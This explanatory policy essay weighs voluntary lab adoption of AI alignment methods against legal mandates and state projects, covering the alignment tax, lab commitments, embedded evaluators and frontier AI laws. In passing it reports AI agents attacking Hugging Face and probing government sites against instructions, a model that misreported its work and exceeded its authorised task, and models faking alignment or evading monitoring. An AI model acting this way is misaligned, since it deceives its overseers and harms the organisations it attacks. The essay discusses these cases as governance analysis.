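# Legal Mandates and State Projects as Alternatives to Voluntary Implementation of AI Alignment by Labs

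## Who would apply an alignment solution, and why the answer matters

AI alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and overseers intend, even when nobody is watching it. Current methods are imperfect, and people worry most about systems that would surpass humans at nearly everything. The companies closest to building such systems are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a few other frontier labs, which train AI models that are among the most capable today.

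Endgame plans describe how the world would get safely through the arrival of AI that surpasses humans, and who would do what. Many of them make a private company the implementer, the body that applies alignment methods when it trains and runs a model. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* is a playbook for an imaginary developer called Magma. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* assumes a "Responsible Leader," meaning a responsible AI company. The labs' own policies also give this role to the company. According to *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each promise to test their models for dangerous capabilities during development and to add safeguards if they find any. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's version as a set of voluntary commitments.

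Relying on the labs to apply an alignment solution voluntarily is a natural choice, since they have the models, the chips and the staff. But it gives the plan a single point of failure, because if the company doesn't apply the solution, the plan fails no matter how good the alignment method is.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) described five situations that differ in how willing institutions are to address the danger. He roughly estimated the risk of AI takeover at 7% in the most willing world and 75% in one where hardly anyone makes an effort. These are one researcher's guesses, but the tenfold difference is a reason not to simply assume that institutions will be willing.

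### Finding a method, adopting it, keeping it

A plan that reads "solve alignment, then build the powerful system" packs three separate jobs into one line.

Finding an alignment method is a research problem. Researchers need a way of training and overseeing models that works, and grounds for thinking it will also work on the next, more capable model. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* treats that confidence as one component of a safety goal and competitiveness as another. Competitiveness matters because a method is hardly a solution if no developer can use it and remain competitive.

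Every lab that could build a dangerous system has to adopt an alignment method once it is found, and the lab that found it may have no control over the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a hopeful account of how adoption could happen. He expects rivals to copy safety techniques once a lab has published them, and expects recruits and customers to reward the labs with better practices. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice won them over, and reports that those companies then take much more interest in it.

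Once an alignment method exists, somebody has to keep applying it in full to each new model, while rivals release products and investors wait. A lab can fail at this simply by shortening a test or skipping the expensive stage for a model that only its own staff will use. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the Boeing 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid under pressure to catch up with Airbus, even though methods for making aircraft safe already existed.

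### The alignment tax

*Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on the research site Alignment Forum, defines the alignment tax, which researchers also call the safety tax, as the extra cost of building an aligned AI system instead of an unaligned one. This cost includes developers' time, computing power ("compute") and lost performance as well as money. If the tax were zero, the aligned system would be just as good, and nobody would have a reason to build the unaligned one. At the maximum, alignment would destroy all of the performance, so a developer would have to choose between an unaligned system and none. The actual tax is presumably somewhere in between.

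Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which dates from the early days of ChatGPT, breaks the cost into three parts:

- **Performance.** The aligned model does worse at some task. Leike measures the loss by the extra compute the model needs, when in use, to get back to the old level. If it must always produce two answers so that the developer can keep the better one, the tax is 100%.
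- **Development.** Researchers, human raters and compute all cost money. Leike's rough guess was that InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, cost 5–20% as much to develop as the GPT-3 model underneath it.
- **Time to deployment.** The alignment work on GPT-3 took about nine months. With the tools already in place, OpenAI could later do the same job in about three.

Delay can be the most damaging part of applying an alignment solution for a lab. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei described how Anthropic held back the first version of its model Claude for about six months, at a real commercial cost.

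How large is the tax in practice? For the performance part, *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let $J(\theta_0)$ be a model's score on reasoning tasks before safety training and $J(\theta)$ its score afterwards. Then

$$\text{tax} = \max\bigl(0,\; J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\bigr).$$

If the score holds steady or rises, the tax is zero. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces experiments, starting in 2021, in which researchers found that safety training can weaken a model. It also lists attempts to reduce the loss, such as freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning during safety training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviews such evidence and concludes that nobody should assume a loss of usefulness is unavoidable, because the studies measure different things.

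The alignment tax is sometimes even negative. Leike reports that people preferred a small InstructGPT model to a plain GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. Labs hardly need a law to make them use a method like that, because customers want the result. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to implement a safety technique when it is simple to add and reduces capability only a little. But nobody knows how large the tax will be for the methods that much more capable systems will need. Leike expected the existing techniques to stop working at some point, and the negative tax to end as a result.

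### Why one company struggles to pay

If several labs have equally capable models and one of them accepts a performance tax, customers who care about the affected task can easily switch to a competitor. Leike thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in such a market. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with more conservative safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less use, though he noted that the products also differed in other ways. He concluded that companies in a highly competitive market can't sustain a significant tax unless somebody enforces the same standards on all of them.

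He made one exception, for AI systems used inside a lab, which have no customers to lose. This matters for endgame plans because many of them rely on AI systems to do the alignment research. If the alignment work for a new model would cost 1% of the model's development budget, a tax of 1,000% on that work raises its cost to only 11% of the budget. Delay still matters because capabilities keep advancing in the meantime.

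In a hypothetical case, a lab called Northgate discovers a training method that aligns very capable models but adds 30% to the compute bill and three months to the schedule. Northgate is in third place, so it publishes the method. Calder, the leading lab, agrees with the paper, but its next model is already in training, so it plans to use the method on the one after that. The next model, trained without the method, escapes control.

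Suppose instead that Northgate is ahead by two months. It applies the method once and loses its lead, because the method takes three months. For the next model, its managers approve a lighter version that takes three weeks. This version passes the same tests but doesn't work. In both cases, the disaster happens even though someone had already solved alignment.

Anthropic has already changed its promises for the reason that troubles Northgate's managers. Its original 2023 policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company reasoned that less careful developers would take the lead if it slowed down and others did not. They also point out that later versions of the old policy had a footnote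 that let Anthropic lower its protections if competitors weren't matching them, so the promise was already weaker than it looked. Anthropic kept the protections it already had in place. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

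The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls this a "collective action problem". Anthropic promises that if it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but this is a non-binding statement of intent.

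Commercial labs are sometimes willing to delay their work for safety. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI had both paused training after their AI agents took real-world actions against instructions. But the pauses followed the incidents, and it probably helped that each company's closest rival was pausing too. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published that month, set out a three-step plan that also depended on others. Anthropic could commit alone only to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress needed other companies and, in part, the government.

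### Three ways a state can come in

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes between reducing the alignment tax and finding ways for developers to bear it. One way to do the second is to persuade individual developers. *Alignment tax*, the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the subject, describes another, which is to arrange coordination that lets a whole group bear the tax. State involvement is mostly an attempt at this group approach. Its several forms are easiest to tell apart by who decides, who builds and who checks. The decider sets what safety work a model needs and when development must stop. The builder, or implementer, trains the model and applies the alignment methods. The checker finds out whether the builder did the work and whether it succeeded.

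Under voluntary implementation, a lab decides on an alignment solution, builds it, and largely arranges how it is checked. Anthropic selects the outside reviewers of its risk reports, though it bars those with a financial interest in the company. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newer promise to give evaluators the same access as employees has already shrunk somewhat because the labs have intellectual property to protect.

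A mandate is a legal duty, backed by penalties, that binds every developer above a threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as American state laws that regulate frontier developers. The existence of these laws does not show how much safety work they compel.

In a state project, one or more governments direct the training of the most capable models. The United States has no such project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a possible version in which the US government races to build advanced AI and to establish control over its development worldwide.

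Informal state direction is government control over private labs through pressure, contracts and existing powers, without a dedicated statute or ownership. Seth Herd's *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* describes a scenario in which a couple of officials visit each leading lab and unofficially ask to follow its progress. Actual intervention can be more forceful. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing unspecified national security concerns.

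| Arrangement | Who decides | Who builds | Who checks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary implementation | The lab | The lab | The lab, plus outsiders it admits | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Mandate | Legislature and regulator | Private labs | Regulator, or auditors under the law | SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 |
| State project | The government | The government, or labs under its orders | The government, unless it sets up a separate body | None yet in the US |
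| Informal state direction | Officials, case by case | Private labs | Whoever the officials ask, with no fixed duty | The June 2026 order to Anthropic |

Only the state project changes who applies the method. Under a mandate, the same engineers at the same companies train the same models, but they may no longer decline to use the method, and their competitors must pay for it too. A mandate would have stopped Calder from putting the method off, but it would have stopped Northgate from using its lighter version only if the regulator could tell that version from the real one.

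### Removing the weak point or moving it

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and objects to entrusting Amodei with so much power. Many people would agree, including Amodei, who has written that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. But taking a decision away from a chief executive means giving it to somebody else, who can also get it wrong.

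Moving the job of implementing alignment from private labs to the state may not reduce the risk of losing control of AI. Barnett and Scher, who compared the dangers of several possible futures, rate that risk as high both under a US national project and in a world of lightly regulated private labs, even though they credit the national project with a centralised ability to implement safeguards. In their ratings, a national project lowers the risk of misuse from high to low but raises the risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule from middling to high. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favour an international halt, so they were unlikely to rate either option well. Herd is more hopeful about government control because fewer developers mean fewer chances for a reckless one, but he also fears concentrated power and a harsher race between states.

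Having a state apply the alignment method, or require labs to apply it, may remove the single point of failure or only move it. A lab can fail because it is unwilling to accept the alignment tax, because it is behind a rival that won't accept it, or because it applies the method badly. A state has obvious tools against the first two problems, at least within its own borders. It is much less clear that a state would apply the method better or notice sooner that it had stopped working. A regulator with a mistaken rule could also lead every lab into the same error, so any improvement in the odds of success depends on whether the new safeguards would fail together.

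## The case for leaving implementation to the labs

Most of the people who know how to train frontier models work at frontier labs, and they would probably end up applying any alignment method, regardless of who was in charge. Supporters of voluntary implementation therefore question whether a government would add anything except delay while its officials learned what the labs' engineers already know.

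### What the labs already have

Alignment researchers need capable models to study. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then couldn't act as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Working on their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, and the labs have them, including the unreleased ones.

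The labs also see problems first. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that one of its upcoming models might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its safety policy. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this themselves. Checking such a model also takes rare skills. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic expects an outside evaluator to be able to notice when a test has failed, for example because the model is only pretending to be aligned. A new public agency would probably have to recruit people with these skills from the labs or from the few organisations that already test models.

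Lab leaders have a personal reason to use a method that works, since a catastrophe would hit them too, and they talk as if they believe one is possible. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that was just as badly aligned might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI has said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control.

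But people who are equally afraid of a disaster can still disagree about what is safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that this would take many years of slowdown, and that nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. If he is right, a sincere and frightened chief executive could still apply a method that doesn't work. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, but as Mowshowitz complains, he doesn't explain how he would find that out.

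The labs also have a commercial reason to align their models. A business that lets an AI agent edit its code wants the agent to stick to the task and report honestly what it did. This incentive is strongest for faults that customers notice. It is much weaker for a model that behaves well until it gets a chance to do serious harm, or for one that only the lab's own staff use.

Finally, labs can act quickly. Amodei promised on September 12 to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and by October 15 six of them had office space there. Legislatures rarely act that fast, and a plan that depends on government action might be delayed for a long time if the government is unwilling. The US president, Donald Trump, didn't want to act. He said in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents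 probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

### The Race to the Top

Amodei calls his theory of how good practice spreads between labs the Race to the Top. He says that it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind. As Amodei describes it in his November essay, the mechanism works roughly like this:

1. A lab adopts a responsible practice and still does well commercially, which shows other companies that they could afford it too.
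2. Rivals copy the safety techniques that the lab publishes.
3. Recruits tell rivals that the practice won them over, customers and journalists sometimes add to the pressure, and the rivals take it up.
4. The lab also publishes detailed analyses of the risks, which help the public to oversee the industry.

Nobody has to direct any of this. Amodei compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it is decentralised.

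Soon after Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would also allow independent evaluators inside, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. OpenAI was under heavy pressure over its own incidents by then, so competition with Anthropic may not have been the main reason. Still, Anthropic's closest rival followed its lead without a law requiring it to.

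Amodei admits that the Race to the Top has a drawback. It works best for the leading company, which has more influence over the others, but a company that stays in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz's objection starts from this admission. He argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so draws its rivals into both races. He considers Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate, so he thinks this is a bad trade. He also points to Amodei's concession, in a footnote, that the Race to the Top still works to some extent from second place.

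Who is right depends on how much Anthropic has improved its rivals' safety work and how much it has hastened their progress, and both are very hard to measure. But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has estimated Anthropic's own speed after reviewing the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely thanks to help from AI. If a leading lab doubled its speed, its rivals would very likely feel that they had to hurry.

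Another weakness is that recruits can only reward what they can see. If Northgate, the hypothetical lab with the three-month alignment method, quietly switched to the three-week version, its interviewers would probably describe the method to job candidates just as proudly. Mowshowitz has a related worry that candidates may praise a practice merely to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about what matters to recruits.

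### Models withheld and training delayed

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

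OpenAI's decision to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is strong evidence for the voluntary position. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*, Astra had fixed an earlier problem with "laziness", and Anthropic launched a competing model the same day that OpenAI cancelled the release. But OpenAI was also under government pressure. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. Astra's faults were also the kind that paying users would notice. Jain said the bar is particularly high for models that OpenAI releases to users, which leaves open how high it is for models it does not release.

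OpenAI's September training pause, which began a few days earlier, was its second in three months. The company's agents had found developer keys at the US Department of Education and reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online. The Los Angeles Times reports that no non-public information seems to have leaked. The evaluator Transluce said agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had also tried to hack into an Education Department website, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. Altman called the Hugging Face attack more severe than any of these incidents, so the company was willing to pause training over less serious incidents than its worst. It later said the pause had a "real competitive cost".

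Anthropic's delay in November was different because, according to Amodei, no particular incident prompted it. To improve security and alignment, the company moved the start of pretraining (the first stage of training) for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with both by then. Amodei called six weeks substantial, since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

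Using its model, the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. That is about one day for every two or three weeks of waiting. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its research and development.

Anthropic also announced that it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Lifland expects this rule to have a larger effect. He estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four, if it stayed in force throughout the period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development.

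These figures measure only how much later the danger arrives. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its model weights much harder to steal, or to fix a real flaw in its alignment training, the delay could be worth far more than three days. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it uses the time this way. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough.

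According to the same post, Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its October prospectus for its stock market listing. The blogger believes that the company did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. So even this sceptic trusts the voluntary delay partly because of a law, though one that protects investors.

Anthropic probably lost more from an earlier delay. Amodei has said the company held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026 and likely gave up a significant part of its several-month lead.

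### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this checking problem. Anthropic has given six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. Infobae reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with these evaluators as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

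Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but generally tries to share such details after an internal review when the matter is important enough. The six evaluators' colleagues can't see what the team sees, and this includes METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

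METR may publish its findings about risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to redact information that falls into narrow categories set in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic also plans a middle tier of evaluators who would get more information than SecureBio and could publish without approval, but would not have METR's employee-like access.

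The terms METR got are generous for a private company to offer. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, says that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control at first over what reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. It also reports experts' concern about reviewers' independence, since the labs choose them.

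Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank examiners are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can tell the world that Anthropic is doing something dangerous, but it can't fine the company or stop a training run. Publicity may well be enough when a company cares about its reputation and the public understands the finding, but it's less likely to be enough when the argument is about redacted evidence and a rival is two months behind.

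### Promises the companies rewrote

The biggest retreat so far came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. The company may well have been right that less careful developers would overtake it. But a promise gives little protection against competitive pressure if a lab can withdraw it when that pressure becomes fierce.

Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53, separate from its own Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that a lab will, if necessary, prepare one document for the law and a different one "for real". A kinder explanation is that companies would promise less if every statement of intent became enforceable. Either way, a lab can more easily rewrite a policy that is outside the legal document.

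Some of Anthropic's newer commitments are also fairly loose. The 14-day rule exempts alignment, security and safety work, and Anthropic itself decides what counts. Making training more stable, for example, could plausibly count as either safety or capabilities work. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic released a new model ten days after Amodei's September call for a slowdown, and two more shortly before its stock market debut. These releases broke no promise, because Amodei had said that pacing did not mean halting model training or technical progress, but they show how much business a lab can continue to do while pacing itself.

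Karpf finds it telling that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the stock market listing. Amodei tells such critics that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. Both are probably right, since the company has made real sacrifices but has chosen which ones to make.

### Why lab leaders ask for law

On November 30, the day Amodei announced the pretraining delay, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It says the company is making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs follow comparable standards. OpenAI has decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, even though the figures are commercially sensitive. But it can't make its rivals publish theirs. Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'*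 quotes OpenAI's argument that shared standards are essential to keep cautious developers from suffering a competitive disadvantage. In September, an OpenAI spokesperson had said that government frameworks have a necessary role in setting broad standards.

In July, 1,224 of the labs' employees signed an open letter saying that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone (full text in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not yet ask for a slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

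Labs that want to slow down together can't always do so by agreement alone. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. By November he was proposing legislation that would bind every frontier company, including his own, and let the government block dangerous training runs. Lifland sees "many huge problems" with that power but supports it because he trusts the companies even less than the government to weigh the risks of their work.

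## The case for binding every developer by law

If Calder, the leading lab in the earlier example, also had to spend 30% more on compute and wait three months longer for each model, Northgate could use its alignment method without falling further behind. This is the main argument for a mandate, which imposes the alignment tax on every developer.

The case for a legal mandate only works if the law also covers the labs that would never volunteer. Amodei warns that one company that doesn't comply could endanger the public, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He wants compulsory rules like those for aircraft and medicines.

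In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord on AI with Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as largely a set of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Even the less keen labs have now made voluntary commitments, but a signatory could abandon them without breaking the law.

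A law also stays in force when a lab's leadership changes. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment under the same chief executive who had made it, and a successor who cared less about safety could drop much more. To escape a legal duty, a company has to get a legislature to repeal it, which is slower and more public than editing a policy. Legislatures do repeal laws, though, and Congress has already considered several ways of overriding the states' AI laws.

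A mandate's most obvious weakness is that it doesn't apply abroad. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a conservative opinion piece hostile to the company, objects that Amodei's proposed law would bind only American labs while Chinese labs release new flagship models nearly every month. The objection is fair, because if the alignment tax is high, a law that puts American labs on an equal footing also gives Chinese labs an advantage over them.

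Amodei would pair the law with tighter controls on chip exports and on China's remote use of data centres. He thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks safety requires many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so he also wants an international agreement.

### Four kinds of duty

A lawmaker who wants labs to align their models can write the duty in four ways:

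- A disclosure mandate makes a developer publish or report something, such as test results or an accident.
- A process mandate makes it go through certain steps, such as writing a safety plan and sticking to it, or hiring an auditor.
- A result mandate sets a level of safety that the model must reach and leaves the method to the developer.
- A technique mandate names the method.

Under a disclosure mandate, Calder might have to admit that it had trained its next model without Northgate's method. A process mandate would hold Calder to its own safety plan, which might not mention the method at all. A result mandate would require Calder to show that its model was safe enough, whatever method it used. Only a technique mandate would require Calder to use Northgate's method, and that requirement would remain even after someone had found a better one.

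In theory, the result mandate is the most attractive because it requires safety itself and leaves room for new research. But its effectiveness is limited by how well the regulator can tell whether a model is aligned, which is a hard problem.

None of the main laws and proposals names an alignment technique:

| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Main duties | Kind of mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
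| California's SB 53 | In force | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents | Disclosure and process |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Disclosure and process |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Disclosure and process |
| EU AI Act, on general-purpose models | In force | Test models; assess and reduce serious risks; report incidents | Process, with a loosely worded result |
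| Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework | Company proposal, June 2026 | Risk reports and outside evaluation, with a possible block | Disclosure, process and a limited result |
| Amodei's five principles | Company proposal, November 2026 | Testing, embedded evaluators, a waiting period, safety thresholds | Process and result |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House | Safety framework, audits, licensed verifiers | Disclosure, process and result |
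| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Keep the ability to shut a system down | Technique, but for shutdown only |
| American AI Security Act | In House committees | Government review before release | Process, plus whatever the reviewers recommend |

### Laws that bind now or soon

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects whistleblowers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

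New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It covers large developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

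The EU AI Act sets a lower computing threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. These duties took effect in August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

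The American state laws mostly require a company to write its own rules and follow them. The EU's law goes a little further by requiring mitigation, but it also lets the developer choose its alignment methods. Northgate could probably obey SB 53 while using its three-week method, as long as its published framework didn't promise the three-month one. Mowshowitz says he doesn't know how to specify a risk report that xAI, Meta, or even Anthropic would find hard to game. He still values the reports because they often contain things that embarrass the lab or alarm everyone else.

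Small fines also undermine the economic argument for a mandate. Suppose that skipping Northgate's method saves Calder $300 million. A $1 million fine wouldn't change Calder's decision even if the regulator were certain to impose it. A fine of $1 million a day for a year would total $365 million, but Calder would still gain on average by skipping the method if the chance of detection were below about 82%. For a leading lab, a ban on releasing its model could easily cost more than either fine, so the power to block models may matter more than the size of the penalties.

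The computing thresholds may also be too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A single larger model is enough to make its developer subject to SB 53, but the duties that apply to individual models could still miss many important ones.

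Anthropic supported several of the state laws but now says they aren't enough. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that AI is advancing too quickly for transparency alone to suffice. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that safety advocates had focused on modest measures such as transparency laws because most policymakers and companies wouldn't consider anything stronger.

Even a modest bill can fail. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed".

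### Anthropic's framework of June 2026

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework mainly for the US federal government. The proposed rules would bind Anthropic itself, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The framework is still worth examining in detail because it specifies which findings would let a government stop a model.

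The rules would cover a developer only if it develops models that take more than 10²⁵ operations to train and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Hot Air objects that Anthropic's computing threshold is ten times lower than the one in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and only about 1% of what frontier models use. Kaplan's figures suggest that the 1% figure is wrong. The financial requirement would also exempt small companies, whatever they trained.

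Covered developers would have to test for four risks: that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, help someone carry out a cyberattack, escape human control, or automate research and development. The last is included because it could speed up or worsen the other three. Developers would also publish their test results, a safety framework that names the responsible executive, and a report on their overall risks at least every six months.

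The six-monthly report would have to cover unreleased models if they were substantially riskier than the released ones. Anthropic's standard for the public version is that a reader should be able to reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone with access to all the company's information.

The company would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The kind most relevant to alignment is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Such deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

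Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would also have to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, get access to the most capable models, and publish its own opinion. Anthropic worries about "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that a government agency could rate the evaluators and assign the good ones at random.

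Anthropic is less definite about the power to block models, and offers it as an option for policymakers to adapt. An agency could act if it found one of these violations:

1. The developer had not completed and published the required reports or independent evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
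4. The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines or stop the developer from deploying further models until it had corrected the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict models already in use.

Anthropic also lists limits on the agency that lawmakers could combine. The agency might have to seek every remedy in court, with a faster process when catastrophe was imminent. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and a developer could challenge its decisions in an expedited review. The most restrictive option would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

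That last limit would protect a lab from an official who wanted to punish it for an unrelated reason. But if the developer and its evaluator both missed a misaligned model, the agency could do nothing, even if its own scientists had noticed the problem. Three of the four violations concern paperwork or the evaluator's working conditions, and the fourth covers only dangers that the developer or evaluator has found.

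Anthropic's framework would let outsiders see much more of how a lab handles alignment, but the lab would still choose its methods. Anthropic says it is more confident about some parts than others and thinks policymakers could begin with a lighter version. It also opposes any federal law that overrides state laws unless the federal rules are at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework.

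### Amodei's five principles of November 2026

In November, Amodei went further than the June framework, which would mainly let the government block deployment. His new principles would also let it block training and a company's internal use of a model. This closes a large gap, because a lab can lose control of a model it never releases.

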